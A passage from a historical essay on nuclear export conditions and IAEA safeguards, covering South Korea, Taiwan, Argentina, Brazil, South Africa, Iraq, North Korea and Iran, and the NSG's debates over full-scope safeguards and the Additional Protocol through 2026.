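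*Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* describes a plan to tell Seoul that reprocessing could jeopardise American nuclear help, in particular a pending loan for Kori II, its second US-built power reactor. Canada, which was about to sell South Korea a reactor, also asked for assurances that Seoul would not build the reprocessing plant. A State Department cable of January 1976 reports a South Korean official's worry that Seoul could not cancel the French contract before Canada's signing deadline of 26 January. Seoul had also bargained in December, asking for "concrete information" about the help it would get in return, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023).

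Park dropped the French plant in January 1976, and Canada signed its agreement that month. He suspended the weapons programme in December. These decisions are hard to credit to nuclear supply alone, because American troops were defending South Korea, and the CIA attributed the January decision to Park's wish to avoid friction in the alliance. France, the alternative supplier, also cooperated with Washington and Ottawa, according to the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions*.

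Taiwan had even less room to resist American pressure. It bought its power reactors from American companies and depended on the United States for protection, and by the mid-1970s most governments no longer recognised it. It ran a Canadian research reactor of the same type as CIRUS and had begun work on a small reprocessing laboratory. In September 1976, under American pressure, it promised in writing not to reprocess, and then dismantled the laboratory. Taiwan did not fully keep its promise. After a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected in 1988 with information about weapons work, the United States made Taiwan shut the research reactor. The United States supplied the fuel, gathered the intelligence and imposed the penalty, so it could act without any other government's agreement.

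### Argentina's reactor and the price of avoiding safeguards

Argentina is the clearest case of a buyer with alternatives, and people often cite it as having paid heavily to avoid comprehensive safeguards. In 1979 it was choosing suppliers for its third power reactor, Atucha II, and for a heavy water plant. Canada and the West German company Kraftwerk Union both bid for the reactor.

Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on non-proliferation, met Swiss officials in Bern on 26 November 1979. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Australia* (1979) records his claim that Argentina was ready to pay half a billion dollars more for West German reactors to avoid the comprehensive safeguards that Canada required. A Swiss official named von Arx replied that Argentina had suffered a huge cost overrun on an earlier Canadian reactor and so had little faith in the low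 Canadian bid.

The Swiss explanation has some merit. *Past CANDU Sales* (1996), a history by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, an anti-nuclear campaign group, describes heavy losses on the earlier reactor at Córdoba. Atomic Energy of Canada had underpriced its share of the $420 million project in 1973 and apparently accepted a 25% ceiling on inflation. By 1975 the company was heading for a loss of $200 million. Defective boilers then delayed the work by more than a year. Although much of the loss fell on Canada, the Canadians had tried to renegotiate, so a buyer could reasonably expect the price to rise after a second low bid.

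Canada's terms were also less consistent than Smith made them sound. In 1979 Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski called it "a serious defeat" that Canada had agreed to transfer heavy-water technology without asking Argentina to defer reprocessing. A note to his memorandum cites Canadian press reports of an offer of a reactor and heavy-water plant "without additional clauses or safeguards". Smith's November account is better evidence of Canada's final terms than the July press reports, but the Argentines had some reason to think the terms might soften.

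The State Department made a more modest claim than Smith did. Tarnoff (1979), in *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Tarnoff)*, wrote that Argentina had split its order among several suppliers "in part" to avoid comprehensive safeguards, and called this a "divide and conquer" strategy. So the half-billion figure is an upper limit on what Argentina paid for looser terms, and no one knows how much of it Argentina paid to get a supplier it trusted more.

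The West German and Swiss terms did lead to safeguards. The IAEA agreed on 15 July 1981 to safeguard Atucha II, and its safeguards on the Swiss heavy-water plant at Arroyito took effect that October, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards in Relation to the Heavy Water Production Plant at Arroyito*. Swiss officials told Smith that their controls would stop Argentina from using Swiss technology to make unsafeguarded weapons material. They said they had met every obligation under the NPT and the guidelines, and that if they asked for more, Argentina could build a heavy-water plant itself and escape all controls. India had made much the same argument in 1960.

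American diplomacy also came late. Switzerland had signed its agreement with Argentina in August 1979, and *Building a 745 MWe pressure-vessel PHWR in the Argentine* (Fischer, Golan and Pieroni, 1982) dates Argentina's letter of intent with Kraftwerk Union to October, a month before Smith reached Bern. Washington then turned to its leverage over Switzerland, but the sale went ahead. A March 1980 letter, catalogued by Dodis as *USA, Nukleare Transportbewilligungen und schweiz. Exporte nach Argentinien* (1980), reports that the Argentine sale would influence how the United States handled Swiss requests concerning nuclear fuel.

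Argentine officials complained, correctly, that Washington was demanding more than the suppliers' guidelines did. In Buenos Aires that March, Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who ran Argentina's nuclear commission, told Smith that denying technology to developing countries had been counterproductive. Smith reported in a telegram, quoted by the State Department, that the two sides "agreed to disagree" on comprehensive safeguards. By August 1983 the Reagan administration had approved the sale to Argentina of 143 tonnes of American-made heavy water owned by West Germany, according to a newspaper report archived in Papers Past. That November Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium, at a plant it had built in secret after the United States restricted its fuel supplies.

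### Tarapur, Brazil and South Africa

The American law had its most awkward result at Tarapur, where the reactors were already under inspection. In the 1963 agreement, the United States had promised enriched fuel for the two reactors and India had promised to use no other. India would not accept comprehensive safeguards, so by 1980 the law stood in the way of further shipments. Carter approved one more large consignment over the objections of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Senate allowed it by two votes. Indian officials argued that if the United States broke its promise of fuel, India would be free of its own promises, including safeguards and the limits on reprocessing. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

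The cut-off therefore threatened the inspected part of India's programme, while CIRUS and the Trombay reprocessing plant used Indian uranium and needed nothing from the United States. A supplier that stops deliveries to a safeguarded reactor puts pressure on the buyer, but it also removes the buyer's main reason to keep accepting inspections. France kept the inspections going by requiring safeguards on the fuel it sold.

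Brazil's programme also divided into inspected and uninspected parts. In 1975 it agreed to buy between two and eight West German reactors, worth $2 billion to $8 billion according to Gall (1976), along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. West Germany refused American requests to cancel the deal, but it obtained IAEA safeguards on both the plants Brazil imported and any copies it built using the technology. On paper, these were stronger than most item-specific safeguards. But the West German enrichment method worked poorly, and from 1979 the Brazilian navy developed its own centrifuges, outside the agreement and without inspection, in what Brazilians called the parallel programme. President José Sarney announced in 1987 that this programme had enriched uranium.

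The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's Safari-1 research reactor in the 1970s and, after the 1978 Act, withheld enriched uranium for the Koeberg power station. South Africa bought replacement fuel for Koeberg through European dealers and made its own fuel for Safari-1, using uranium from an enrichment plant that also produced the material for six bombs. The refusals gave the government a civilian reason to keep that plant running, though they did not start the weapons programme.

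### What brought the holdouts under comprehensive safeguards

Between 1990 and 1994 Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all accepted the inspections they had refused for years. The 1992 decision came too late to be the cause, because Argentina and Brazil announced in November 1990 that they would negotiate comprehensive safeguards, and South Africa had a comprehensive agreement in force by September 1991.

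The conditions that individual suppliers imposed may still deserve credit in the cases of Argentina and Brazil, though the evidence is mixed. Germany adopted comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply in 1990, the year of the joint announcement, when both countries had large, unfinished German-designed reactors. Both were short of money and wanted access to foreign technology in general, much of which the United States controlled. The timing is suggestive, but Canada and the United States had demanded the same thing since the late 1970s, and Argentina and Brazil built enrichment plants during those years.

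The evidence for political change is stronger, though the return of democracy was only part of that change. Dunlap, a historian of the two programmes, finds that serious efforts at nuclear cooperation began nearly a decade before either Argentina or Brazil returned to electoral democracy. Their military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980 but continued work on enrichment and reprocessing. The civilian presidents who followed, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina from 1983 and Sarney in Brazil from 1985, invited each other to see their countries' secret enrichment sites. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, wanted better relations with Washington, and in September 1990 Collor publicly closed a shaft that the Brazilian military had dug for a nuclear test.

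In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Brazilian inspectors examine Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors examine Brazilian ones. An agreement among the two states, ABACC and the IAEA then put all their nuclear material under safeguards. It came into force on 4 March 1994, before either country had joined the NPT, which both had long denounced as discriminatory. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group recognised such a regional arrangement in its guidelines as an interim substitute for an Additional Protocol.

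American diplomats in Buenos Aires had foreseen something close to this. *Telegram From the Embassy in Argentina to the Department of State*, sent in November 1979, argued that the "most effective and long-lasting" way to comprehensive safeguards was for Argentina to settle matters jointly with Brazil under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The embassy also wanted to keep supplying small amounts of fuel to stay in contact with Argentine officials. Supply conditions probably made the 1990 choice more attractive once the rivalry with Brazil had faded.

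South Africa's decision to disarm owed less to supply restrictions. In 1988 it agreed with Angola and Cuba that Cuban troops would leave Angola and Namibia would become independent, and the Cold War was ending. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, ordered the bombs dismantled and joined the NPT in July 1991. When he disclosed the programme to parliament in March 1993, he cited the 1988 agreement and the end of the Cold War, and said that the weapons had become an obstacle to South Africa's international relations. Ending the country's isolation would also restore its nuclear trade, but fifteen years of denied fuel had not persuaded his predecessors to give up the weapons.

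### Why the suppliers agreed in 1992

Meanwhile, the suppliers' position had shifted. By March 1991 France had indicated that it was ready to accept comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply, according to Stewart, and that June it announced that it would join the NPT. Once it joined, every member of the group would belong to the treaty, and the old objection to tying trade to the NPT would no longer apply. By October 1991 Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted the condition nationally, and Germany, with Australian support, proposed writing it into the guidelines, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023).

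This changed the suppliers' commercial incentives. A supplier that had already given up sales to buyers without comprehensive safeguards gained from a rule that stopped its competitors from making those sales. Suppliers also had fewer sales to lose, because by April 1992 South Africa was under comprehensive safeguards and Argentina and Brazil had signed their agreement. That left India, Pakistan and Israel as the main states the rule would shut out. None of the sources lists the shrinking market among the suppliers' motives, but it must have made consensus easier to reach.

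Stewart treats the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme as the main reason the group reconvened. Strulak calls the Gulf War "a major factor" and also credits the end of the Cold War. But Iraq's programme does not explain the comprehensive safeguards rule, because Iraq was an NPT member with such safeguards and would have met the requirement. The group responded to Iraq with a second set of guidelines, covering some 65 dual-use items, which 27 governments adopted at the same meeting in Warsaw.

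The new rule appears in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). Suppliers should not authorise transfers of trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The statement allows two exceptions:

- *Safety.* A supplier may sell in exceptional cases when the transfer is "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities", provided that safeguards apply to those facilities.
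- *Existing deals.* The policy does not apply to existing agreements and contracts, although suppliers "underline the importance" of bringing all supplies into line.

The IAEA's 2013 text of the guidelines sets the cut-off at 3 April 1992. For governments that joined the group later, the rule covers only agreements drawn up after they joined, so a new member could keep supplying its old customers. The group still could not go beyond "restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing. The rule was also not a treaty obligation. Each government had to apply it through its own export licences, and no one could stop a member from interpreting the exceptions broadly.

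Stewart notes that by 1994 other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were complaining about Russia's plans to supply India with enriched uranium and a power station. Russia maintained that the power station fell under an agreement the Soviet Union had made in 1988, before the cut-off. France applied the new rule and stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur plant, so China, which had not joined the group, provided fuel in 1995. Russia shipped more in 2001, invoking the safety exception. Most of the other members objected that the shipment broke Russia's commitments, but they had no penalty to impose, and the reactors kept running.

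## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: buyers that accepted inspection and evaded it

Like Iraq, Iran and North Korea could have met the suppliers' 1992 rule while hiding nuclear work from inspectors. Iran had also accepted comprehensive safeguards in the 1970s. North Korea's agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, a week after the rule's cut-off date, and the country later tested a bomb.

### Iraq and the unvisited buildings at Tuwaitha

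Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and bought research reactors from the Soviet Union and France for its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the largest, a 40-megawatt reactor that the French were still building, because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium. After that, inspectors had the Soviet reactor, a very low-power French one, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a storage facility to check.

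Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalled that inspectors came twice a year and that the facilities they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former inspectors describe hundreds of buildings behind an earth bank at least 30 metres high, which Iraq had built after the Israeli attack. Inspectors had no routine right to enter the other buildings. The IAEA could have sought a special inspection, but it did not try to use that power at an undeclared site anywhere until 1993. Just before the 1991 Gulf War, it still described Iraq's respect for safeguards as "exemplary", according to Hymans (2014).

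After the Gulf War, the Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq at any time. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat and the weapons centre at Al Atheer. Iraq said Tarmiya made transformers, but inspectors who visited in May noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. In Vienna, a veteran of the Manhattan Project identified from their photographs one building that would have enriched uranium to about 5% and another that would have enriched it further.

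The Iraqis had been building calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. In late June guards kept a second inspection team out of a military camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with calutron equipment.

On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Documents that inspectors seized in Baghdad that September described work on an implosion bomb. According to Milhollin (1993), in *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, two former inspectors estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from producing its first critical mass of weapons material when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

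Iraq had also planned to use uranium that was under IAEA inspection. In 1995, after the official who had supervised its weapons programmes defected, Iraq disclosed an attempt to recover HEU from its safeguarded reactor fuel. According to a 1995 IAEA report, Iraq had aimed to turn the uranium into metal by April 1991, but the work was behind schedule when bombing stopped it in January. Inspectors visiting twice a year might well have missed such a diversion, because HEU in irradiated fuel takes only one to three months to convert into weapon components.

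### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, enlarged his safeguards advisory group from 14 members to 20 in the autumn of 1991 and asked it for proposals. In December 1993 the Board endorsed a reform plan called Programme 93+2, named for the staff's plan to finish within two years, before the NPT conference of 1995. The Model Additional Protocol did not appear until 15 May 1997, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*.

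Rich Hooper, who managed the programme, says in the PNNL history that every element of Iraq's weapons effort began at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA was already visiting. He concluded that inspectors needed assurance about the rest of a declared site, information about a state's equipment purchases, and the chance to talk to the people who did the work.

Baute (2004), in *Timeline IRAQ*, argues that with the protocol's powers, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office and had an interest in defending the reform, but his argument is persuasive for Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have asked to see the building next door. It is weaker for Tarmiya and Rashdiya, the Baghdad suburb where Iraq did its centrifuge work. Inspectors would have needed a reason to go to either site, and before the war national governments held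 what little extra information existed. Even the tips that governments gave the IAEA in the spring of 1991 pointed to centrifuges, and the IAEA learned of the calutrons only after the first inspection.

The unrestricted access that the Security Council imposed did work. By early 1994 Iraq had no weapons-usable material left. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived programme. He was right, but the United States and its allies invaded that month.

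### North Korea joins the treaty but delays inspection

North Korea asked the Soviet Union for nuclear power reactors in the 1980s. Moscow had insisted on safeguards for the research reactor it supplied earlier, and the IAEA had applied them since 1977. According to the International Peace Institute (2010), the Soviet Union would apparently supply the power reactors only if North Korea joined the NPT, which it did on 12 December 1985. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from his history of the agency, also describes this condition as "widely reported". Neither account cites a Soviet document.

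The Soviet Union never delivered the power reactors, and North Korea held off inspectors for more than six years. The treaty allowed it 18 months to bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force, but it took nearly five years longer. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that North Korea said it felt threatened by American nuclear weapons in South Korea. In 1986 North Korea started up a reactor it had built at Nyongbyon, and around 1987 it began building a reprocessing plant there. The reactor used natural uranium and graphite, so it did not need imported enriched fuel or heavy water. The Soviet condition, as reported, required only that North Korea join the treaty, so North Korea met it without admitting any new inspectors.

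### The plutonium accounts and the refused inspection

North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration on 4 May 1992. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it all came from a single reprocessing run in 1990. Plutonium and waste from the same run should have matching mixtures of isotopes, but the IAEA found a mismatch, which indicated several runs. North Korea had therefore separated more plutonium than it had declared, though nobody could say whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

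The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared buildings of a type normally used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to disguise them, partly by planting trees. Samples of any waste inside might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. It refused to let the IAEA in, saying the buildings were military.

In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to comply.

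In a document that the United Nations (1995) circulated at an NPT conference, North Korea attributed the discrepancy to a solution left over from an early plutonium experiment. It said that it had explained this to Blix in May 1992, and that he had demanded the inspection before his staff had begun to recalculate. Inspectors could have tested this explanation by sampling the waste. They could also have checked it against the reactor's spent fuel, but in May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel so hastily and chaotically that the IAEA could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

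### The Agreed Framework: what each side delivered

In June 1994 the United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang to calm the crisis, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would give up its own plutonium plants in exchange for two imported reactors that would run on imported low-enriched fuel. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a US-led consortium, would build the reactors at an estimated cost of $4 billion, with South Korea paying more than half.

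The table compares the main promises with what had happened by the end of 2002. It relies mostly on Fischer and on the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

| Promise | Result by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| *United States and partners:* two reactors, about 2,000 megawatts in total, by a target date of 2003 | KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| *United States and partners:* 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready | Regular but sometimes late deliveries, which KEDO suspended from December 2002 |
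| *Both:* steps towards diplomatic relations | No diplomatic relations |
| *North Korea:* a freeze on its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant, with IAEA monitoring | North Korea kept the freeze, with inspectors always present, until December 2002 |
| *North Korea:* full compliance with safeguards before key nuclear parts arrived | 17 rounds of technical talks, with no progress on the main issues |
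| *North Korea:* dismantling of the frozen plants by the time the new reactors were complete | Never fell due |

The freeze was worth having because it stopped North Korea's work on a 50-megawatt reactor, due for completion in 1995, that Fischer says could have made 40–50 kg of plutonium a year, or five to six significant quantities. The oil was fairly cheap by comparison. American payments to KEDO from 1995 to 2003 add up to about $404 million, based on Congressional Research Service (2008) figures.

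The oil was only partly monitored. KEDO had delivered 1.9 million tonnes by July 1999, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. GAO found that nobody had arranged to monitor the oil in storage or in transit. State Department officials acknowledged some evidence that North Korea had put perhaps 5% of it to unauthorised uses.

Each side had grounds for complaint. At a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing, the subcommittee heard that KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind with its oil deliveries, and that North Korea had begun maintenance work at the reprocessing plant in response. The order of the exchange caused a deeper problem, because North Korea did not have to open the two suspect buildings until much of the first reactor was complete, which observers in 1994 expected to take at least five to seven years. In September 2000 the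 IAEA determined that it would need three to four years to check the original declaration. To finish before the key parts were due in mid-2005, the checks had to start by mid-2002 at the latest, but North Korea had not agreed even to discuss them.

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Such a programme would have been outside the frozen plants, so the inspectors at Nyongbyon could not have seen it. KEDO stopped its oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze because the deliveries had stopped, and within ten days it was cutting seals and disabling cameras. It expelled the inspectors on 27 December and declared that it was leaving the NPT with effect from 11 January 2003. By April it claimed to have almost finished reprocessing its spent fuel, which would give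 it enough plutonium for five or six weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

### Iran: Russian fuel and two spells of wider inspection

Iran dealt openly with Russia while covertly obtaining centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish a power reactor at Bushehr that a West German company had left incomplete, and the reactor joined the grid in 2011. Under a February 2005 agreement, Russia supplies the fuel and Iran is to return it after use, so that Iran would not keep the plutonium it contains. In late October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that Iran expected to move spent fuel at Bushehr into dry storage early the next year, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Some of the fuel is therefore still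 in Iran. That alone is not a breach, because spent fuel has to cool for years before anyone can ship it.

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran signed the Additional Protocol the next year but has never brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran has applied the protocol provisionally twice and stopped both times.

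| Period | What Iran accepted |
|---|---|
| May 1974 – December 2003 | Comprehensive safeguards |
| December 2003 – February 2006 | Comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol |
| February 2006 – January 2016 | Comprehensive safeguards |
| January 2016 – February 2021 | Both, plus extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal |
| February 2021 – June 2025 | Comprehensive safeguards, but no access to centrifuge workshops and no early notice of new plants |
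| Since June 2025 | Visits to many undamaged sites in late 2025, and since the 2026 war only to Bushehr |

The first period ended as the IAEA's Board was reporting Iran to the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010, the Council adopted a series of resolutions demanding that Iran halt enrichment, and Iran did not comply with most of their provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The second period followed the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It ended nearly three years after the United States left that deal.

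The protocol gave inspectors more access. In September 2020 they used the protocol to enter one of two undeclared sites and take environmental samples, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. But they got in only after a separate agreement with Iran. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, chiefly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites.

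Iran's most dangerous material, however, was in its declared programme. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Comprehensive safeguards set no limit on how far a state may enrich, so the agreement let the IAEA count this stock but not object to it.

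### Inspectors' access to Iran in late 2026

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo. Under it, inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities by November, but not to the bombed ones, IAEA (2025) reported. On 20 November the Board requested information on the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

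Since then, Bushehr has been the only facility open to inspectors, who visited it in June and September. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency also does not know the exact location of the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran announced the plant the day before the first attacks, and inspectors have never seen it, according to Weiss (2026), *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*. In mid-November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's demands, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

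Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed the attacks for any supposed non-compliance, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported. But the Board found Iran in non-compliance the day before the first strike. The attacks help explain why inspectors cannot enter the bombed plants, and the IAEA has itself said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. They do not explain why Iran has also closed to them ten declared facilities, apart from Bushehr, that the June 2025 strikes left untouched.

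The exception at Bushehr more likely exists because the reactor needs Russian fuel, which the NPT prohibits Russia from supplying without safeguards. Iran also gives up little by admitting inspectors, because the site has no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

### What access would have caught each failure

Short-notice access to any building at Tuwaitha would probably have been enough to find the undeclared work there. At Tarmiya, and for North Korea's enrichment programme, inspectors first had to learn where to look. Environmental samples, records of equipment purchases and intelligence from other governments could have shown them. Baker notes that the hidden programmes that comprehensive safeguards missed were all abandoned or discovered before they produced a weapon. But it took a war to expose Iraq's programme and an exile group to expose Iran's. North Korea's plutonium declaration is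 the best evidence for ordinary inspection, because within months of the first visit, laboratory analysis showed that it was false.

*Refusal after delivery or promise.* Wider inspection rights would have helped less here, because North Korea and Iran refused openly. Requiring access before supplying the goods would have helped. The Soviet Union could have withheld the reactors until a safeguards agreement was working, and the Agreed Framework could have required access to the two waste buildings first. North Korea might have rejected that, and in Fischer's view the United States had decided it could accept doubt about past plutonium but not further production.

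Cameras and seals let inspectors see at once that North Korea was ending the freeze, but could not stop it from using the spent fuel still on its territory. In Iran, a nearly complete count of the uranium became much less useful once inspectors could no longer check whether it had been moved. In both cases, shipping sensitive material out of the country would have left less to lose track of.

Inspectors had already reported the breaches, but suppliers were unwilling or unable to punish them, and more access would not have solved that problem. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the IAEA Board's first report. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA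 board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, and Russia is also the supplier with the most direct hold over Bushehr. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", as Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reported.

KEDO, by contrast, punished North Korea quickly, stopping oil shipments within two months of the American announcement. Before the end of December, North Korea had expelled the inspectors it had accepted partly in exchange for the oil.

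## The attempt to make the Additional Protocol a condition of supply

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors much of the access they lacked in Iraq, but the NPT does not oblige any state to accept it. In 2004 the United States asked suppliers to refuse sales to states without the Protocol, as they had done since 1992 with states that lacked comprehensive safeguards. The NSG has since made the Protocol a condition only for buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and it allows an exception to that condition.

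### The American proposal of February 2004

The proposal followed the exposure of the Khan network, which had sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Bush (2004) announced seven measures on 11 February 2004, two of which concerned what suppliers should sell. He wanted the NSG to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants, while states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing would get reliable fuel at a reasonable cost. He also proposed that from the next year "only states that have signed the Additional Protocol" should be allowed to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes.

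A signature was an easy requirement to meet. Iran, which had signed two months earlier, would have met it, but Brazil and Argentina would not have. The United States itself had signed but not ratified the protocol. The Senate consented in March 2004, but Bush did not sign the instrument of ratification until 30 December 2008 (Crail 2009, *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*).

The NSG decides by consensus, so a single government could block the plan. According to Lucas's *The Bush Proposals*, the group did not adopt Bush's proposals at its May 2004 meeting. Six members had not signed or not ratified the Protocol themselves: Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Estonia, Russia and Ukraine. Those that had not signed, such as Argentina and Brazil, would have been voting to cut off their own imports. Lucas gives the example of Framatome ANP, a subsidiary of Areva and Siemens, which had recently won a contract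 worth about €44 million to help Brazil with steam generators for its Angra 1 reactor. Under Bush's rule, it might have had to turn the work down. Other members also had customers without the Protocol. China had supplied a reactor to Algeria, and Argentina had agreed to build one for Egypt.

The suppliers had agreed more easily on the 1992 rule because it required nothing new of NPT members without nuclear weapons, and the main states it shut out had no vote in the group. Bush's proposal would have required more of treaty members in good standing than the treaty did, and by 2004 Argentina and Brazil belonged to the NSG and had a vote.

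The idea stayed on the NSG's agenda without advancing. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) traces it through the group's public statements. In 2000 the group encouraged states to conclude a Protocol, in 2005 it acknowledged that members were discussing a condition of supply, and in 2006 it adopted an "approach" to those discussions. It then set the general condition aside until it had settled the rules on enrichment and reprocessing, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2010).

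### The objections

Brazil mainly objected that the Protocol places more intrusive requirements on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states neglect their treaty duty to disarm. At the 2010 NPT review conference, it said it would not sign without more progress on disarmament, including a timetable. The obligations are indeed unequal, since all five nuclear-weapon states and India have protocols that "vary significantly" from the model text, according to NTI (2021). The Arms Control Association reported that the US Senate insisted on procedures to manage inspectors' access because it feared that inspections might compromise information of "direct national security significance".

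One reply is that the Protocol exists to find hidden weapons work, which would be a breach in Brazil but not in the United States. That does not address Brazil's other objections, which were to the cost and regulatory burden. It is also unclear whether disarmament would have changed Brazil's mind. Brazilian officials warned that Brazil would be less likely to accept the Protocol if the United States failed to ratify New START, a treaty with Russia limiting nuclear weapons. The United States ratified it, and ten years later Brazil still had not signed the Protocol.

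Brazil's second objection concerned industrial secrets. Lucas writes that Brazil saw itself as a future exporter of nuclear technology and claimed the same right as the United States to protect its know-how. In June 2010 Samuel Pinheiro Guimarães, the minister of strategic affairs, attacked the Protocol as a tool of industrial espionage by advanced nuclear states. Managed access, which the model text already allows, partly meets this concern. Hibbs suggests that Brazil also wanted to avoid declaring stocks of high-level radioactive waste, which could reveal undeclared nuclear work in its past. The two motives are hard to separate because Brazil's centrifuges came out of the navy's once-secret programme.

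South Africa, which had signed the Protocol itself, objected that the NSG should not require an agreement that states were free to refuse. Russia takes a similar position, supporting wider adoption but stressing "the voluntary nature and inadmissibility of imposing it as a mandatory measure", according to Hiroshima for Peace. The IAEA's General Conference calls the decision to conclude a Protocol "sovereign" in its resolutions. Many developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement also argue that extra conditions contradict Article IV of the NPT, which promises cooperation in peaceful nuclear energy.

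South Africa's objection is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding. If every reactor vendor required the Additional Protocol, a country that wanted nuclear power and could not build its own reactors would have no real choice but to sign. The condition would become more effective as more suppliers adopted it, but buyers would also have less choice. The usual reply is that no supplier has to sell, so a condition of supply forces nobody to sign. That is true when one supplier sets the condition, but not when all of them do.

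Argentina gave little public explanation for its refusal. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011) reports that Argentina had no real problem with signing the protocol and held back out of consideration for Brazil, with which it shares the inspection agency ABACC.

### The 2011 compromise, clause by clause

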